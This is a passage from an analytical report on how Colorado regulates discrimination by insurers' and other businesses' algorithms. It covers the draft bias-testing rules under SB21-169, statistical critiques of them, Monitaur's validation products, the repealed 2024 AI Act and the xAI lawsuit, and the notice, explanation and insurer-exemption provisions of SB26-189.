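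Huang and Hooker's statistical objection is that the usual measures of uncertainty treat the price differences a regression fails to explain as chance, although a pricing algorithm always gives the same applicant the same price. The unexplained differences arise because the regression is an imperfect copy of the pricing formula. Huang and Hooker applied a variable test to quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers. The usual calculation, which treats the two regressions as independent although both use the same prices, found no significant shifts in the coefficients. The corrected calculation found significant shifts at all 34 insurers, and the shifts at 16 of them exceeded the 10 percent minimum. The quotes were for a single type of driver and the racial data were ZIP-code averages, so the results show how much the choice of calculation matters but do not prove that any insurer discriminated.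 The correction would be useful mainly in a revised rule, because the 2023 draft has no significance test for coefficient shifts and counts every shift as a failure.

Huang and Hooker also proposed reversing the burden of proof. An insurer would pass only if its data showed the gap was within the permitted range, and fail only if the data showed it was outside. Otherwise the result would be "insufficient information". The small insurer with 300 applicants, which would have stopped testing under the Division's draft, would get that result because its true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 14 points.

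### The life insurers' alternative

The American Council of Life Insurers presented its own draft in June 2024. According to Xin and colleagues, it gave insurers more choice of outcomes and control variables and let them use BIFSG, or an older version of it that omits first names, or another approved method. It also changed the purpose of the regression by controlling for the model's output, so that the test would detect only racial differences not already present in the output.

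Suppose an insurer's model recommends denying Black applicants more often because they have lower credit scores, and its underwriters follow every recommendation. A test of approvals that controls for the recommendation would find no racial gap, because applicants with the same recommendation get the same decision. The test could detect underwriters who treated Black applicants more harshly than the model recommended, but it could miss discrimination by the model, which is a central concern of SB21-169.

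In July, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed the flexibility of the insurers' draft, including the option to use several methods of estimating race. But its subcommittee on life underwriting asked what "model outcome" meant, since a model's output might already reflect the control variables. It suggested limiting the search to variables that contributed "materially" to an unfair result and asked what remediation could involve besides removing variables. It also questioned whether a regression was the right starting point, and whether Colorado had enough life insurance applications to give statistically significant results for each product and underwriting method.

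After a meeting between the Division and insurers on September 3, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) added that premiums are generally a poor outcome to test because they depend on many factors outside the models. That is a good reason not to attribute every difference in premiums to a model, but SB21-169 covers pricing, so regulators would still need a way to check whether external data make insurance more expensive for a protected group.

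The Division has adopted neither draft. ResourcePro reported that it still had no testing rule when it widened the reporting waiver in June 2026, and no later adoption was known as of December 2026. Whether a future rule would use BIFSG is also uncertain. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) raised this question and criticized the method's error rate.

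### Monitaur's case for independent testing

Monitaur encountered the problem of missing race data early. Its unsigned article *Model Assurance*, first published in summer 2021, mentions Colorado among the states increasing their oversight of models. The company admitted in the article that it "did not fully appreciate" how hard it would be to assure fairness when an insurer does not know who belongs to a protected class. It was working with insurers on several approaches to independent validation and expected "a long journey".

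Monitaur still argues for independent validation, which usually means that people who did not build a model check it. The company argues on its blog that most teams test whether their AI works, whereas independent validation examines "whether the right questions were even being asked". Habayeb did not sign these texts, so the specific advice on testing is the company's. In his 2023 letter to the NAIC, he supported measuring differences between groups, so he probably agrees with them.

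Independent testing would help with the weaknesses in Colorado's draft. The hypothetical insurer's seven-point gap could fall below five if its staff chose a different control variable or way of assigning race, and the team that built the model has a reason to prefer the choice that passes. Huang and Hooker would require insurers to commit to all such choices before looking at the data, which gives similar protection. The draft required neither independent testing nor this advance commitment. Even an outside validator is not entirely independent if the insurer selects and pays it, as Monitaur's customers do.

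Monitaur described two products in its post on SB26-189, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions. FlightSim tests a system before launch in its intended use, combining real data with synthetic scenarios to check for bias and other faults. The use matters because an insurer might use the same credit score to refuse applicants or only to decide who can skip a medical exam, with very different effects on approval rates. Record logs a model's inputs, outputs and decisions in production and monitors it for bias and drift. Monitaur claims that Automate, the product line that includes both, automatically provides evidence for "nearly 40%" of required governance controls. That figure refers to general AI governance frameworks, and the company does not show how it calculated it, so it is weak evidence of compliance with SB21-169.

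The post does not apply these products to the draft testing regulation, so the uses described here are inferences. A log of production decisions could supply the approvals, premiums and model versions that the tests and reports require. The insurer would still need names and addresses to estimate race. Synthetic applicants could not replace the real applications in the draft's tests, but they could help the insurer correct a model. The insurer could create two applicants who differ only in their credit scores, see how the decision changes, and test a revised model before using it on customers. Synthetic applicants could not show how many Black applicants in Colorado have low credit scores or whether people with low scores die younger.

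Even with real data on deaths, the insurer would need a legal standard. Suppose people with low scores die at 1.2 times the rate of similar applicants, but the model uses 1.5. A validator could document the discrepancy and calculate how much of the seven-point gap it causes. Someone would still have to decide how much excess harm makes the model unlawful, and the Division has not adopted a rule on this.

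## Colorado's 2024 AI Act and the 2026 law that replaced it

In May 2024, while the Division was still considering how life insurers should test their models, Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, a general law on discrimination by AI systems. It would have applied to employers, landlords, lenders and other businesses as well as insurers, but it never took effect. The legislature delayed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189 (SB26-189), a narrower law that mainly requires businesses to tell people when software has influenced an important decision about them.

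### The Colorado AI Act and its repeal

The Colorado AI Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. Developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them, would have had a duty of reasonable care to guard against discrimination by the systems, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The act would also have required risk management programs, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures, according to the law firm Proskauer. For example, a bank would have had to record each year what its loan-scoring model was for, what data it used and how it might discriminate.

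Technology companies complained that the act would be expensive and would hold back innovation. Governor Jared Polis supported a postponement and called a special session in August 2025, at which lawmakers moved the act's effective date from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, to allow time for revisions, StateScoop reported. A working group that Polis had set up proposed a new framework in March 2026.

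Before the legislature acted, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court on April 9. xAI brought six claims, citing the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. It argued that the act would force developers to abandon objective truth-seeking for the state's views on topics such as racial justice, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The US Justice Department joined the case and alleged in its own complaint that the act itself compelled discrimination by race, sex and religion, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reported.

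All three parties then asked the court to pause the case. On April 27 a magistrate judge barred Colorado from investigating or penalizing violations that occurred up to 14 days after the court's ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

Polis signed SB26-189 on May 14. As the law firm Davis Polk noted, it omits the 2024 act's duty of reasonable care, risk management programs and impact assessments. SB21-169 still requires insurers to have a risk management framework, so Colorado requires one for a life insurer's pricing model but not for an employer's hiring model.

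### What a consumer receives under SB26-189

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that uses personal data to produce a score, recommendation or other output that "materially influences" a consequential decision. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The law excludes advertising, whereas SB21-169 covers insurers' marketing. Senate Bill 26-189 applies to businesses of any size and to nonprofits, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

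A landlord might use software that scores rental applicants on their credit, income and court records. Before using the score, the landlord must give clear notice of this and explain how to get more information. A prominent link beside the online application is enough.

The landlord rejects the application, which is an "adverse outcome" and triggers the renter's other rights. An offer on worse terms would count only if the terms were likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access to the apartment. A deposit of $3,000 instead of $1,000 might qualify, but an extra $50 probably would not.

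Within 30 days of the decision, the landlord must describe it in plain language and explain what role the score played. The landlord must also explain the renter's rights and provide a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, as well as the types and sources of personal data used. The attorney general's draft rules would require the landlord to give the principal reasons for the outcome, and generic references to internal policies would not be enough, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

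If the file contains an eviction that belongs to someone else with the same name, the renter can ask how to obtain the data and correct the error. The law does not require the landlord to correct opinions, predictions or scores, so the renter can dispute the eviction but not what the software infers from evictions.

Correcting the file does not by itself reopen the decision, but the renter can request human review by someone who is trained, has authority to override the decision, looks at the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind the score. However, the landlord has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. A landlord who has already rented the apartment to someone else might argue that reconsideration would be pointless.

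The landlord can explain the score only if the software company has explained it first, so developers must give deployers a general statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, the system's known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. They must also report material updates. Developers may protect trade secrets, but must tell the deployer if they withhold information it needs for its disclosures. Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years to demonstrate compliance.

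Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, and that act's penalties apply because SB26-189 sets no amount. If the attorney general considers a violation curable, the business gets 60 days to fix it after receiving a notice. The attorney general can skip the notice and cure period for knowing or repeated violations, and the cure provision expires on January 1, 2030.

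Following every step would not show whether using the score leads to Black renters being rejected more often than they should be, because the renter learns about only one decision and this law does not require the landlord to compare groups. People can still sue under existing anti-discrimination laws. In those lawsuits, SB26-189 divides fault between the developer and the deployer, and it voids most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

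### How the two laws treat insurers

Both laws make an exception for insurers that are subject to SB21-169. The 2024 act treated an insurer as fully compliant if it was subject to that statute and to any rules the insurance commissioner had adopted under it. The exception also covered developers of AI systems used by insurers, if they too were subject to those requirements. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the 2024 act's protections for insurers and several other groups as "absent or underdeveloped", but the protection for insurers was underdeveloped rather than absent.

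SB26-189 states that insurers and affiliated entities "subject to the requirements of section 10-3-1104.9" (SB21-169) "are in compliance" with the new law in the practice of insurance. It does not mention Regulation 10-1-1 or any other rule. On its natural reading, the exemption covers any insurer subject to SB21-169, even if the insurer does not obey that law or the Division has not written rules for that type of insurance.

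| Type of insurance | Does SB21-169 apply? | Does Regulation 10-1-1 apply? | Duties to customers under SB26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual life, private passenger auto, health benefit plans | Yes | Yes, where the insurer uses external data or models that rely on it | None; the law treats the insurer as compliant |
| Homeowners | Yes | No | None; the law treats the insurer as compliant |
| Title | No | No | At least the explanation after an adverse outcome |

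The exemption means an auto insurer does not have to offer human review under SB26-189, but it must keep the records that Regulation 10-1-1 requires and give drivers enough information to act on when their premiums rise.

A homeowners insurer gets the exemption without those duties. If it refuses a customer because of a score built from purchasing records, SB26-189 does not entitle the customer to an explanation or human review, and Regulation 10-1-1 does not require the insurer to document the score. SB21-169 still prohibits unfair discrimination, but its ban on discriminatory uses of data operates through the commissioner's rules. Other laws may help, such as the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act if the score comes from a credit report. The text does not make the exemption depend on whether rules exist for the insurer's type of insurance, and the 2026 law dropped the earlier reference to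 rules, but one could argue that an insurer is not "subject to the requirements" of SB21-169 until such rules exist.

Supporters promoted the bill partly as a remedy for unexplained insurance prices. In *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado Senate Democrats argued that people who see their insurance rates "mysteriously skyrocket" because of automated technology deserve to know the criteria. But the enacted law leaves that to the insurance commissioner. It amended SB21-169 to allow, but not require, the commissioner to adopt or update rules on the notices insurers give consumers. This power took effect when the governor signed the bill.

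SB21-169 excludes title insurers, so they are in the opposite position. If a covered system leads a title insurer to refuse a home buyer, the insurer must provide the 30-day explanation "to the extent applicable". The act is unclear on whether the insurer must also give advance notice and offer correction and human review. It probably must offer correction and human review, since the explanation has to tell consumers about their rights to both.

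The exemption also covers only the practice of insurance, so an auto insurer that uses software to screen job applicants has the same duties to them as any other employer.

The exemption now lists only insurers and affiliated entities, so it does not appear to cover an independent company that sells scores to insurers. If it doesn't, then starting in January the vendor of a driving score will have to give the auto insurer documents on the score's intended uses, training data and limitations. This would help insurers somewhat with secretive vendors, although a vendor could still withhold its formula as a trade secret.

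### Monitaur's reading of SB26-189

In its article on SB26-189, Monitaur argues that the law makes "clear, defensible records" a statutory requirement rather than a recommended practice. The three-year retention rule supports this for businesses the law covers. But the act requires only modest records. It suggests version numbers and change logs, and does not require a permanent log of every decision, which Monitaur sells. Most insurers have no record-keeping duty toward policyholders under this law. Their duty to keep records comes from Regulation 10-1-1, if it applies to them.

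Monitaur's second argument is that manual questionnaires, validation scripts and self-assessments will not scale. This is convincing for a lender that rejects 50,000 applicants a year and must explain each decision within 30 days, but a landlord with twelve apartments could manage with a form letter and a folder of records. The act does not require either of them to automate.

Monitaur also overstates what developers must produce. It describes the requirement as "comprehensive technical documentation", but SB26-189 requires a general statement, a description of data categories and known limitations. Monitaur recommends its testing product as a source of evidence for these documents. Testing could make them more accurate, but the law does not require developers to look for unknown limitations.

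Monitaur mentions an exemption for "certain insurers already in compliance with existing state insurance laws". The exemption is broader than that, because an insurer need only be subject to SB21-169 to qualify. Monitaur's phrase is closer to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill as introduced, which would have exempted entities to the extent that they complied with certain other legal duties. On Monitaur's wording, an insurer that breaks Regulation 10-1-1 might lose the exemption and also owe its customers explanations, but under the enacted text it would answer only to the Division.

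Habayeb's own 2023 letter to the NAIC predates both laws, and it is unclear whether he has commented on either of them elsewhere.

### The position in December 2026

SB26-189 is still due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan was treating that date as the deadline. The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by the same day. His office published a draft on August 11, revised it on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, but no final rules were known by early December. The statute does not make its effective date depend on the rules, so businesses would owe the notices and explanations even if the rules were late. Davis Polk, however, wrote that the law takes effect on January 1 provided the rulemaking is complete.

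Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that obligations under the rules begin at least twelve months after publication. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw objected, reasonably, that this statement does not bind the office later. The Chamber also wanted a narrower presumption about when a system materially influences a decision. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

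The xAI lawsuit makes enforcement harder to predict. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended, and Monitaur's article describes SB26-189 as subject to a federal court stay. But the judge issued the April order before SB26-189 existed, in a case about the 2024 act, so it is unclear whether the order applies to the new law. The new law also removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the suit's main target. xAI could still object that the required notices and explanations compel speech, but it would probably have to revise its claims. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the case might delay the effective date.

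A stay on penalties would leave the duties in place, so title insurers and vendors of insurance scores have reason to prepare for January. Most personal insurers need to prepare only their hiring systems, unless the commissioner uses the new power to require notices to policyholders.
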